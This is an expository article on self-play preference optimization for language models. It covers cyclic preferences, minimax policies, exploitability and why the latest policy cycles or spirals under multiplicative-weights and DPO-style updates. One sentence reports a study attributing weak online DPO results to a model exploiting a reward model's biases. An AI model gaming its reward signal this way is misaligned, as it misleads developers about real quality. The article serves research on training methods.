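# Cycling and convergence when a language model is trained on preferences against its own latest version

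## The preference game and what counts as success

Preference optimization is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better of two, and the training algorithm makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. The judge can be a person or a second model fitted to people's choices. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used algorithm, originally worked from a fixed collection of comparisons. In each round of iterative DPO, the latest model writes new responses, the judge compares them, and the algorithm trains the model on those comparisons. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that also works in rounds, each of which trains the model against its previous version.

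Such a loop has a best response to find if the judge's preferences form a ranking. But if they contain a cycle, a model can beat its predecessor in every round and still return to where it started, so it is not obvious what the loop should reach. The usual answer comes from game theory.

### Comparisons and cyclic majorities

For a fixed prompt, the preference matrix P has entries P(y,y′), the probability that the judge prefers response y to response y′. Every comparison has one winner, so P(y,y′) + P(y′,y) = 1, and we set P(y,y) = 1/2. It is often easier to work with the margin matrix A = P − 1/2, which shows how far each response's probability of beating another is above or below 1/2. It satisfies A(y,y′) = −A(y′,y).

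A policy, written π, is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. When two policies each draw a response and the judge compares them, π beats π′ with probability

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) P(y,y′) π′(y′), summed over all pairs y, y′.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this formulation to fine-tuning language models. They average over prompts, but the analysis of a single prompt still holds if the policy can treat each prompt separately.

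Most preference training assumes much more about P. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score r(y) and makes P(y,y′) a logistic function of the difference r(y) − r(y′). Preferences of that form are always transitive, meaning that if response 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 3, then 1 beats 3. Majority preferences can be intransitive even when every individual's preferences are transitive. Munos and colleagues give an example with three annotators, X, Y and Z, each of whom has transitive preferences over three responses.

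| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Annotators X and Z prefer response 1 to response 2, Y and Z prefer 2 to 3, and X and Y prefer 3 to 1. An annotator drawn at random from the three therefore prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, each with probability 2/3. Preferences with such a cycle are intransitive, and no score r can reproduce them, since it would have to satisfy r(1) > r(2) > r(3) > r(1). One person's choices may also form a cycle, and Wu and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky, published in 1969, as evidence.

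A slightly more general version of the cycle is the simplest case in which the training loop can go wrong. Response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3 and response 3 beats response 1, each with probability 1/2 + a. With a = 0.3 the preference matrix is:

| P(row beats column) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **2** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **3** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

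Annotators who each hold a strict ranking cannot produce a cycle this strong. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three cyclic preferences, so the three probabilities add up to at most 2, which caps a at 1/6, the value in the table of annotators. At a = 0.3, some individual judges must themselves be inconsistent, such as a preference model that weighs accuracy in one comparison and tone in another. The larger margin makes the arithmetic easier to follow, and the argument is the same for any a above zero.

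Policies can also form a cycle when responses do not. Munos and colleagues show this with an example based on nontransitive dice. The responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and the higher number always wins. The first policy draws uniformly from {2, 4, 9}, the second from {1, 6, 8} and the third from {3, 5, 7}. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. So a cycle of win rates among versions of a model does not prove that the judge's preferences over responses are cyclic.

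### The minimax policy

When preferences form a cycle, no response is best, but we can still look for a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposed this as the goal of learning from pairwise comparisons and called such a policy a von Neumann winner. Munos and colleagues call it the Nash equilibrium of the preference game. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls it the minimax winner and traces it to work on voting from the 1960s onwards. We call it a minimax policy, defined formally as a policy π that maximizes its worst-case win rate, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

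Such a policy guarantees a win rate of one half because of the game's symmetry and John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Suppose two players each choose a policy and each wants to win the comparison. Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Both players have the same options and the rules treat them alike, so the second player can also guarantee v, which holds the first player to at most 1 − v. The minimax theorem applies to any game of this type with finitely many options and opposed interests, so the highest win rate that one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can hold them. Hence v = 1 − v, and v = 1/2.

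The theorem depends on letting players randomize. In the three-response cycle, a player who must commit to a single response can guarantee a win rate of only 0.2, because every response loses to another 80% of the time. A player who picks each response with probability 1/3 wins against response 1 with probability (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.8)/3 = 0.5, and by symmetry the same holds against responses 2 and 3. Against an opponent who mixes responses, the win rate is an average of these numbers, so it is also 0.5. The uniform mixture is therefore a minimax policy. It is the only one, because winning at least half the time against every response requires π(1) ≥ π(3), π(3) ≥ π(2) and π(2) ≥ π(1), which forces the three probabilities to be equal.

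In many cases the minimax policy simply gives the same response every time. This happens when there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response with probability above 1/2. If c is the Condorcet winner, the policy that always answers c wins at least half the time against any response, and so against any mixture of responses. No other policy does, because a policy that sometimes answers something else loses more than half its comparisons to an opponent that always answers c.

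When there are many options, there may be no Condorcet winner. Dudík and colleagues simulated users who compared search-engine rankings, and found that the chance of a Condorcet winner fell quickly as the number of rankings grew. Of the more than a million preference matrices they sampled, the vast majority had a minimax policy that used one option or three, and none used more than five. These proportions come from search rankings and simulated clicks, so they are weak evidence about language models, but they suggest that a cycle of three is the natural small case to worry about.

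Another option is to choose the Copeland winner, the response that beats the largest number of others. Dudík and colleagues object that duplicates can change the winner. If an exact copy of response 1 is added to the three-response cycle, response 3 beats two others while every other response beats one. Response 3 becomes the Copeland winner, although response 2 still beats it 80% of the time. The minimax policy only has to split response 1's one-third probability between the two copies. This seems a serious objection to counting victories for a language model, because many of its possible responses differ only by a comma.

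Reward-based training can also produce a very different policy after a small change in the mix of annotators. Munos and colleagues describe three types of annotator whose combined preferences form a cycle. When the types are equally common, the minimax policy is uniform. If one type becomes slightly rarer than the others, the minimax policy shifts only slightly, but the best-fitting scores put one response marginally ahead, and a policy that maximizes the score always gives that response. If the same type instead becomes slightly more common than the others, the score-maximizing policy switches to a different response. Swamy and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation with three populations and three options, where the method that learned a reward typically settled on a single option, far from the minimax policy.

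An even mixture may not be desirable in a deployed assistant, because it gives different answers to the same prompt, and each of those answers loses heavily to some alternative. The argument for it is that when majorities are cyclic, every fixed answer also loses heavily to some alternative, while no opponent has a systematic advantage over the mixture, at least.

### Measuring the distance from the goal

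Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short. It is the best win rate that any opponent can reach against the policy, minus 1/2:

exploitability(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − 1/2.

Exploitability is never negative, since an opponent can always copy π and win half the time, and it is zero exactly when π is a minimax policy. To find the strongest opponent, it is enough to check single responses, because a mixture's win rate is a weighted average of the win rates of the responses in it. In the three-response cycle, a policy that always gives the same response has exploitability 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is a. A policy that gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is most vulnerable to response 3, which beats it 56% of the time, so its exploitability is 0.06.

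Many papers report the duality gap instead. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, define it as the highest win rate any opponent achieves against π, minus π's lowest win rate against any opponent. Both win rates come from the same match-up, so they sum to 1, and the gap is twice the exploitability. For a policy that always gives response 1, the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The factor of two matters only when comparing error bounds across papers. Dudík and colleagues record preferences on a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles every margin and is another source of confusion.

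### Frozen and moving opponents

The opponent in a given round is the policy whose responses are compared with those of the policy being trained. It is easy to confuse with the reference policy, which the trained policy is penalized for moving away from. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The same policy can serve as both opponent and reference, but either can stay fixed while the other changes.

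Training against a frozen opponent is an ordinary optimization problem, because some policy has the highest win rate against that opponent and training can move toward it. That policy may still be a poor one. If the frozen opponent is the mixture with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best reply without a KL penalty is to give response 3 every time. This raises the win rate against the opponent from 50% to 56%, but it also raises exploitability from 0.06 to 0.3. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that the objective of identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains against a fixed distribution, doesn't guarantee good performance against stronger opponents.

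Replacing the opponent with the latest policy keeps the contest close. Once a model beats a frozen opponent almost every time, the comparisons no longer separate its good responses from its better ones. Munos and colleagues trained summarization models both ways and had a large language model judge the results. The model trained against the frozen starting model beat it 94% of the time, and the model trained by self-play beat it 98% of the time. When the two trained models were compared directly, the self-play model won 79% of the time. The researchers had not tuned the methods individually and warned against reading the results as a ranking, but a gap that large is hard to see from the scores against the starting model alone.

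The more common reason for refreshing the opponent is to keep the training data current. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists reliance on a static dataset among DPO's significant limitations, because feedback on old responses may have little relevance to what the model now writes. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying how often they gave the latest weights to the model generating the training responses. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which won 27.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions. DPO on responses generated once, before training, raised the win rate to 53.2%. Refreshing the generator every ten updates gave 81.6%, and refreshing it at every update gave 83.1%. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose less, from 47.4%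 to 53.7% with old responses and to between 57% and 59% with refreshed ones.

In the instruction-following runs, a reward model scored each response separately, so the training signal could not contain a cycle. The experiment is good evidence for using fresh data, but it does not show what happens when preferences are intransitive. Fresh data also does not always help. In tests on Danish tasks in *CroCo* (2026), DPO on a fixed dataset improved a 9-billion-parameter model by about 0.6 points, while online DPO left it within 0.2 points of its starting score. *CroCo* attributes this to the model learning to exploit the reward model's biases when it trains on live scores.

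### The last policy and the average policy

Training for T rounds produces a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, …, π_T. The last iterate is π_T, which developers normally deploy. The average iterate picks one of the T policies uniformly at random and answers with it, so its probability for a response is the average of the T policies' probabilities. Averaging the weights of the T networks generally gives a different policy, though Munos and colleagues try a moving average of weights as an approximation that takes little compute.

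Suppose that three successive policies in the three-response cycle always give responses 1, 3 and 2, respectively. Each new policy beats the one before it 80% of the time. Each has exploitability 0.3, the highest possible in this game, while their average, the uniform mixture, has exploitability zero. A developer who looked only at win rates against the previous version would see steady success but deploy a policy no better than the one the loop started from.

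Deploying the average instead is awkward. Zhou and colleagues call storing and running every past model prohibitive. Storage is the bigger problem, since answering a prompt requires running only the one model drawn for it, but keeping many full copies of a large model in service is expensive. A guarantee for the average iterate therefore does not automatically cover the model people use. Munos and colleagues warn that under standard update rules the individual policies may oscillate around the equilibrium while their average converges to it. The relevant test for deployment is whether the exploitability of π_T itself falls towards zero as the rounds go on.

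## One training round as a formula

Whether the last policy gets closer to the minimax policy depends on how each round changes it. Self-play methods differ mostly in how they fit the new policy π_{t+1} to the judge's comparisons of π_t's responses. If we assume that the preference matrix is known and the fit is perfect, we can write the result of a round in one line.

### Opponent, reference and step size

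The formula depends on the preferences, the opponent μ, the reference policy ρ and the step size η, which sets how much weight a higher win rate gets relative to the KL penalty.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses separate parameters for the opponent and the reference. The opponent is a mixture, λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0, where π_0 is a fixed source of responses such as an older model. The reference is a geometric mixture, proportional to π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α), where π_ref is a fixed policy. A developer can train against the latest model while penalizing distance from the original model (λ = 1, α = 0), or train against old responses while letting the reference move (λ = 0, α = 1).

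### The closed form

Suppose that the new policy maximizes

η · P(π ≻ μ) − KL(π ‖ ρ).

We call this objective linear because it uses the win rate without a logistic or other transformation. The win rate P(π ≻ μ) is the sum over responses y of π(y)·P(y ≻ μ), where P(y ≻ μ) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. The penalty KL(π ‖ ρ) is the sum over responses y of π(y)·log(π(y)/ρ(y)).

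To find the maximum, define a candidate policy

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ μ)) / Z,

where the normalizing constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives η · P(y ≻ μ) = log(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms in ρ cancel and what remains is

log Z − KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique maximum. The general round is therefore

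π_{t+1}(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ μ)).

With ρ = μ = π_t, this becomes the multiplicative weights update:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

Wu and colleagues take the update from Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's 1990s work on repeated games. Each round changes the log-ratio of two responses' probabilities by η times the difference between their win rates. In the three-response cycle with a = 0.3, responses 1, 2 and 3 beat the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with probabilities 0.53, 0.41 and 0.56, so responses 1 and 3 become more common and response 2 becomes rarer.

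The update also comes with a guarantee against the previous version. Keeping π_t unchanged would score η/2 on the objective, since a policy wins half the time against itself and pays no penalty. The maximizer scores at least as much, which gives

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)/η.

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) describe this as monotonic improvement in *Direct Nash Optimization*. The inequality holds for any preference matrix, including a cyclic one, so it doesn't show how the new policy does against opponents other than its predecessor.

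### The named methods

SPO, from Swamy and colleagues, uses the win rate against π_t as the reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. SPPO, from Wu and colleagues, is meant to produce the same update through a regression that is easier to run on a language model. Direct Nash optimization (DNO), from Rosset and colleagues, is meant to produce it too, with a different loss. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents INPO, which adds a pull toward a fixed policy. The paper also describes online IPO, which it credits to Calandriello and colleagues (2024).

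| Method | Opponent | Reference | Step size | Fitting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | π_t | π_t or a fixed policy | 1/β | Logistic loss on pairs |
| Online IPO | π_t | Fixed policy | 1/τ | Squared loss on pairs |
| SPO | π_t | π_t | η | Reinforcement learning |
| SPPO | π_t | π_t | η | Squared loss on single responses |
| DNO | π_t | π_t | η | Cross-entropy loss on pairs |
| INPO | π_t | Mixture of π_t and a fixed policy | η | Squared loss on pairs |

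The papers use the same symbols for different quantities. Wu and colleagues use η for the step size, as we do, but Rosset and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use it for the inverse of the step size. Chen and colleagues use β for the step size, but DPO papers use β for its inverse.

INPO's reference combines two policies because the method has two KL penalties. One, with strength τ, keeps the policy near a fixed π_ref, and the other keeps it near π_t. Zhang and colleagues replace the first penalty with its linear approximation at π_t. Solving for the new policy then gives the general formula with ρ ∝ π_t^(1−ητ) · π_ref^(ητ), which is Chen and colleagues' geometric mixture with α = 1 − ητ. INPO starts from π_1 = π_ref, so its first round is an ordinary multiplicative weights update, and the π_ref penalty has an effect only from the second round.

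Online IPO uses only the fixed reference, and τ sets both the penalty and the step size. The method samples new responses throughout training, so its opponent changes with every gradient update. It can converge only to a fixed point, π ∝ π_ref · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ), which is a regularized equilibrium and in general not the minimax policy.

### Avoiding the normalizing constant

The constant Z is a sum over every response the model could write, and there are too many to enumerate. SPPO approximates Z, while the methods that train on pairs cancel it.

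SPPO starts from the logarithm of the multiplicative weights update:

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z.

Wu and colleagues treat this equation as a regression problem. They sample K responses from π_t for each prompt and estimate the win rate of each one by averaging its comparisons with the whole sample. Estimating Z as well would take further samples and more queries to the judge, so they set log Z to η/2. The loss for one response is then

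[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η · (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]²,

where P̂ is the estimated win rate. Minimizing it raises the probability of a response that wins more than half its comparisons and leaves a response that ties where it was.

The approximation log Z ≈ η/2 is good when the step size η is small. The average of P(y ≻ π_t) over responses drawn from π_t is exactly 1/2, so log Z is never below η/2. With η = 1 and the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), log Z is 0.502, so the error is negligible. Wu and colleagues work out two extreme cases for a large sample of responses. If a coin flip decides the winner of each pair, log Z tends to η/2. If the responses have a strict ranking and the better one always wins, log Z is about 0.54η at η = 1 but close to η when η is around 1,000.

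Their experiments used η = 1,000. At that value, log Z in our example is about 558, not 500, and the error reverses part of the update. Response 1 beats the policy 53% of the time, so the SPPO loss raises its probability. The exact update would cut that probability to nearly zero, because with such a large step nearly all the probability goes to response 3, which wins 56% of the time. So with a large η, SPPO is less like multiplicative weights than like a rule that favors every response that wins more than half its comparisons. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the constant helps only if it is near the true value.

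INPO takes a different route. If we write the closed form for two responses, y and y′, and divide one by the other, Z cancels. Let

h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(ρ(y)/ρ(y′)),

which measures how far the policy has shifted toward y and away from y′, relative to the reference. The policy we want satisfies

h(y, y′) = η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)]

for every pair. A squared loss on this equation would have the right solution, but it still contains two win rates that someone would have to estimate. Zhang and colleagues remove them by drawing y and y′ independently from π_t, asking the judge for a single comparison, and minimizing

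[h(y_w, y_l) − η/2]²,

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. They prove that the two losses differ only by a constant that does not depend on π.

A single comparison is enough because the least-squares fit does the averaging that SPPO does beforehand. For a given pair, the judge's answer sets the target for h(y, y′) to either +η/2 or −η/2, and the average target is η · A(y, y′), the margin of the direct comparison. In a cycle, no policy can match all the direct margins, because the values of h around the cycle must add up to zero, while the three average targets add up to 3aη. The fit instead gives each response its average margin against π_t, which is its win rate minus 1/2. For example, response 3 loses to response 2 in a direct comparison, so the average target for h(3, 2) is −0.3η. But response 3 does better than response 2 against π_t as a whole, so the fitted value of h(3, 2) is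 +0.15η.

IPO's loss has the same form. With τ = 0, INPO is IPO with π_t as both the source of responses and the reference. Online IPO uses the fixed π_ref as the reference and 1/(2τ) as the target.

DNO also compares pairs, so Z cancels here too. It labels each pair with a probability, σ(P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)), rather than the judge's answer, where σ is the logistic function. The policy's prediction is σ(h(y, y′)/η), with π_t as the reference, and training minimizes the cross-entropy between the label and the prediction. Each label depends only on the two responses' win rates against π_t, so a policy can match all the labels even when the judge's preferences form a cycle. That policy is the multiplicative weights update. In this idealized version, the choice of training pairs doesn't change the result as long as the pairs cover the responses, although Rosset and colleagues show that it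 affects how much data the fit needs.

### Why iterative DPO is a different update

Iterative DPO also trains on pairs, but its logistic loss uses the outcomes of direct comparisons. Each response y has a score θ(y) = β · log(π(y)/ρ(y)). When the judge prefers y_w to y_l, the loss for that pair is −log σ(θ(y_w) − θ(y_l)), the same loss used to fit a Bradley–Terry model to the judge's choices. The new policy is then proportional to ρ(y) · exp(θ(y)/β).

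When both responses come independently from μ, Chen and colleagues show that the best-fitting scores satisfy a balance condition. For every response y,

Σ μ(y′) · σ(θ(y) − θ(y′)) = P(y ≻ μ), summed over all y′.

So the fitted Bradley–Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the sample, even if it mispredicts individual comparisons. IPO and INPO match the same averages without the logistic function, which is why they have a closed form and DPO generally does not. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to classify the methods, with a logistic link for iterative DPO and a linear one for SPPO and INPO.

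If the judge's preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with scores r, then θ = r satisfies the condition whatever μ is. The sample affects only how quickly DPO approaches this solution. Chen and colleagues prove that the solution is independent of μ only under Bradley–Terry preferences. With any other preference matrix, it depends on which pairs the algorithm was trained on, and collecting more data from the same source does not remove this dependence.

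In the three-response cycle, DPO's ranking depends on how often each response is sampled, and no ranking is more correct than another. If the sample is uniform, every response wins half its comparisons, so the scores are equal and the policy stays at its reference. If responses 1, 2 and 3 appear with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, DPO ranks response 3 first, then 1, then 2. With probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, it ranks response 1 first, then 2, then 3.

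Like DPO, the multiplicative weights update depends on the sample, because the sample is the opponent. More importantly, one round of multiplicative weights can change the log-ratio of two responses by at most η, because win rates lie between 0 and 1, whereas DPO scores are unbounded. If one response always wins, its best-fitting DPO score is infinite, and only stopping training keeps the policy from putting all its probability on that response.

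The two updates nearly agree when no response does much better or worse than the policy. The logistic function has slope 1/4 at zero, so for win rates close to 1/2 the scores are approximately 4 · (P(y ≻ μ) − 1/2), up to a shared constant. Iterative DPO with coefficient β then behaves like multiplicative weights with step size 4/β. Chen and colleagues find the same factor of four when they analyze DPO near the uniform policy. However, Wu and colleagues point out that iterative DPO has not been proved to reach the equilibrium.

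### One round on the three-response cycle

We can now compare the rules from the same starting policy, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which has exploitability 0.06. For multiplicative weights with η = 1, multiply each probability by the exponential of its win rate:

- response 1: 0.5 · e^0.53 = 0.849
- response 2: 0.3 · e^0.41 = 0.452
- response 3: 0.2 · e^0.56 = 0.350

These add up to Z = 1.652, and dividing by Z gives 0.514, 0.274 and 0.212. SPPO with its constant η/2 gives the same result to three decimal places.

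INPO and online IPO also need a fixed reference, and we use the uniform policy. For online IPO, we hold the opponent at π_t and solve the round completely, which the actual method does not do. For iterative DPO, the reference is π_t and the balance condition gives scores of 0, −0.49 and 0.12.

| Rule | New policy | Win rate against π_t | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, η = 1 (SPO, SPPO, DNO) | 0.514, 0.274, 0.212 | 50.4% | 0.072 |
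| INPO, η = 1, τ = 0.1 | 0.497, 0.278, 0.225 | 50.3% | 0.066 |
| Online IPO, τ = 1 | 0.343, 0.304, 0.353 | 50.4% | 0.012 |
| Iterative DPO, β = 1 | 0.550, 0.202, 0.249 | 51.3% | 0.104 |
| Iterative DPO, β = 4 | 0.515, 0.273, 0.212 | 50.4% | 0.072 |

Every new policy beats the old one, yet exploitability rises under all the rules except online IPO. Response 1 was already too common, but it beats the current policy, so most of the updates make it even more common. Response 2, the only one that beats response 3, becomes rarer, so an opponent that always answers with response 3 does better than before. Iterative DPO with β = 1 has the highest win rate against its predecessor and the highest exploitability because it takes the largest step in the same direction.

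Online IPO's low exploitability is partly luck, because the uniform reference happens to be this game's minimax policy. Any rule that pulls the policy strongly toward that reference will have low exploitability here, but with a poor reference the same pull would produce an exploitable one.

### How training departs from the formula

Experiments on language models follow these formulas only loosely, and they often change how pairs are chosen. Wu and colleagues sample five responses to each prompt but train on only the two with the highest and lowest average scores, a method used earlier for Snorkel, an iterative DPO model. On the three-response cycle, if the sample matched π_t's proportions, this rule would select response 3 as the best and response 2 as the worst. A DPO dataset would then record a win for response 3, although the judge prefers response 2 in 80% of direct comparisons. This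 moves DPO closer to multiplicative weights, since the label now reflects average win rates. But the label omits the size of the difference between those rates, and response 1 gets no direct training. The same selection would also invalidate INPO's proof, which needs two independent draws from π_t.

In the practical version of DNO, Rosset and colleagues don't have exact win rates, so they keep only pairs with a large margin and treat the better response as a certain winner. That turns the loss into DPO's, with π_t as the reference. They also add responses written by GPT-4 to the comparisons, so the opponent is a mixture of the current model and a stronger teacher rather than the current model alone.

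The judge in these experiments is usually another model. Rosset and colleagues use GPT-4, while Wu and colleagues use PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters. PairRM takes two responses together as input, so its preferences can form cycles. Zhang and colleagues run INPO with both a pairwise preference model and a Bradley–Terry reward model, which cannot produce a cycle.

Training also usually stops before it reaches the minimum of the loss. In each round, Wu and colleagues make one pass over about 20,000 prompts in batches of 64, or roughly 310 updates, at a low learning rate. With η = 1,000, the target for a response with a 56% win rate is to raise its log-probability by 60, which multiplies its probability by e^60. Training is very unlikely to get that far, so the learning rate and the number of updates probably determine the actual step at least as much as η does.

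Finally, Wu et al. and Zhang et al. each train for only three rounds. The formula describes repeated updates to the responses for one prompt, but in these experiments no prompt is used in more than one round. Any cycling has to carry over from one set of prompts to the next through the model's shared weights, and three rounds leave little time for it to appear.

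## Why the latest policy settles on a clear winner and circles without one

We keep the idealized setting of one prompt, known preferences and a perfect fit in every round, and let the rounds continue. The current policy is both the opponent and the reference, so nothing ties the loop to a fixed policy. If there is a Condorcet winner and the steps are small, the latest policy converges to it. If there is no Condorcet winner and no two responses tie exactly, the latest policy circles, and the circles widen if the step size is fixed.

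The update is easiest to analyze in terms of margins. Let (Aπ)(y) = P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 be the margin of response y against the policy π. Multiplicative weights then reads

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · (Aπ_t)(y)),

since subtracting 1/2 from every win rate changes only the normalizing constant. The margins of responses drawn from π_t average to zero, because a policy ties with itself. Most of the results below follow from that fact.

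### Training to the best reply

Without a KL penalty, each round trains the policy all the way to the best reply to its predecessor. In the three-response cycle, as described earlier, the policy always gives response 1 in one round, response 3 in the next, response 2 in the round after that, and then response 1 again. Each version loses to the version from two rounds earlier with probability 1/2 + a, so exploitability stays at a however long the loop runs.

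To avoid bad updates, some self-play systems accept a new version only if it beats the best one so far. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020) describe this rule in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* and trace it to the board-game programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The rule doesn't prevent cycling, because every new version in the cycle beats the one it replaces. A match against the version from two rounds back would show the cycle.

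### Small steps give closed orbits

A KL penalty makes the policy move gradually, so one might hope that it would settle in the middle. To check, let the step size shrink towards zero and measure time so that one round lasts η. The update becomes a smooth motion:

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) · (Aπ)(y).

This is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978 as a model of evolution. The probability of each response grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the response's margin against the current policy.

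Suppose the minimax policy π* gives every response some probability, as it does in the three-response cycle. No response can have a positive margin against π*, because a minimax policy doesn't lose to any response. The margins against π* also average to zero over responses drawn from π*, and every response has positive weight in that average. So every margin against π* is zero.

Now track the divergence KL(π*‖π). Because π* is fixed, only the terms −π*(y) · log π(y) change over time, and log π(y) changes at the rate (Aπ)(y). Hence

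d/dt KL(π*‖π) = −Σ π*(y) · (Aπ)(y) = Σ π(y) · (Aπ*)(y) = 0.

The second equality holds because A(y,y′) = −A(y′,y), and the last holds because every margin against π* is zero. The policy's KL divergence from the minimax policy therefore stays constant.

For three responses and a uniform π*, a constant divergence means that the product π(1)·π(2)·π(3) is constant. A policy that starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a product of 0.03, so it moves around the closed curve of policies with that product. The uniform policy is not on this curve because its product is 1/27, or about 0.037. Exploitability therefore rises and falls but never reaches zero.

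### Finite steps spiral outward

Real rounds have a positive step size, and that makes matters worse. The logarithm of the update is

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η · (Aπ_t)(y) − log Z_t,

where Z_t is now the average of exp(η · (Aπ_t)(y)) over responses y drawn from π_t. Averaging this equation over π* removes the middle term, as before, and leaves

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π*‖π_t) = log Z_t.

The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least the exponential of the average. The average margin is zero, so Z_t ≥ e⁰ = 1 and the divergence never falls. It stays the same only if all the margins are equal, which means they are all zero and π_t is already a minimax policy.

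The divergence also grows without limit if π* is the only minimax policy. If it stayed below some bound, the policies would stay in a closed region that excludes π* and keeps every probability above some positive level. In that region log Z_t is at least some fixed positive number, so the divergence would rise by at least that much every round and eventually exceed the bound. Because the divergence is unbounded, some response's probability must come arbitrarily close to zero.

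For the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with η = 1 and a = 0.3, the divergence rises from 0.0702 to 0.0720 in one round. When η is small, the increase is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the margins under π_t. The motion around the orbit is proportional to η, so the outward drift is much slower.

### How fast the policy circles

Near the uniform policy, we can replace the update with a linear one. Write π_t as the uniform policy plus a small deviation δ_t. To first order,

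δ_{t+1} = δ_t + (η/3) · Aδ_t.

On deviations that sum to zero, the matrix A has eigenvalues ±ia√3, so each round multiplies the deviation by

1 ± iηa/√3.

The multiplier's imaginary part rotates the deviation around the uniform policy. The multiplier's magnitude is √(1 + η²a²/3), which exceeds 1 for every positive step size.

With η = 1 and a = 0.3, the distance from the uniform policy grows by about 1.5% a round, or about 72% over a full loop of about 37 rounds. With η = 0.1, it grows by about 6% over a loop of about 363 rounds. We calculated these figures ourselves, and they are not published measurements.

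Chen and colleagues study the same preference matrix and reach the same condition for instability when the reference is always the latest policy. If only a share λ of the opponent's responses comes from the latest policy and the rest from a uniform source, λη replaces η in the multiplier, so the drift slows but continues for any λ above zero. They find the same qualitative behavior for iterative DPO.

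In the linear approximation, the current policy's win rate over an earlier version also depends on the angle between them on the loop. The current policy beats every version from the last half-loop and loses to versions between half a loop and a full loop old. With the settings above, it beats its last 18 predecessors and loses to the 18 before those. Three rounds of training cover about a twelfth of a loop, so a developer comparing versions within those rounds would see progress every time.

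Larger steps shorten the loop. Iterative DPO is commonly run at β = 0.1, where the equivalent step size, 4/β, is 40. At that size, a perfect fit would multiply a small deviation from the uniform policy by about seven in one round. Actual training stops short of a perfect fit, so it takes a much smaller step.

The linear approximation fails far from the uniform policy, and the policy spends longer at each successive corner, where it gives mostly one response. With η = 10 and the starting policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), it gives mostly response 3 for two rounds, then response 2 for four, response 1 for five and response 3 for six. After ten rounds, it gives response 1 about 99.9% of the time, and exploitability has risen from 0.06 to nearly 0.3. The runs lengthen because changes in log-probability accumulate, so a response that has lost for many rounds has a large deficit to make up before it becomes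 common again.

A large step size η does not reproduce the three-round cycle of best replies, because after t rounds each response's log-probability reflects the sum of its margins against every opponent so far. With a very large η, the next policy is therefore close to the best reply to the average of all past policies, of which the latest is only one.

### Convergence to a Condorcet winner

The same divergence falls when one response, the Condorcet winner c, beats all the others. The minimax policy π* then always answers c, so KL(π*‖π) is −log π(c). Let m be the smallest margin by which c beats another response. In continuous time, log π(c) grows at the rate (Aπ)(c), which is at least m · (1 − π(c)) and stays positive until c has all the probability. The log-odds log[π(c)/(1 − π(c))] rise at a rate of at least m, so the total probability of the other responses eventually shrinks exponentially.

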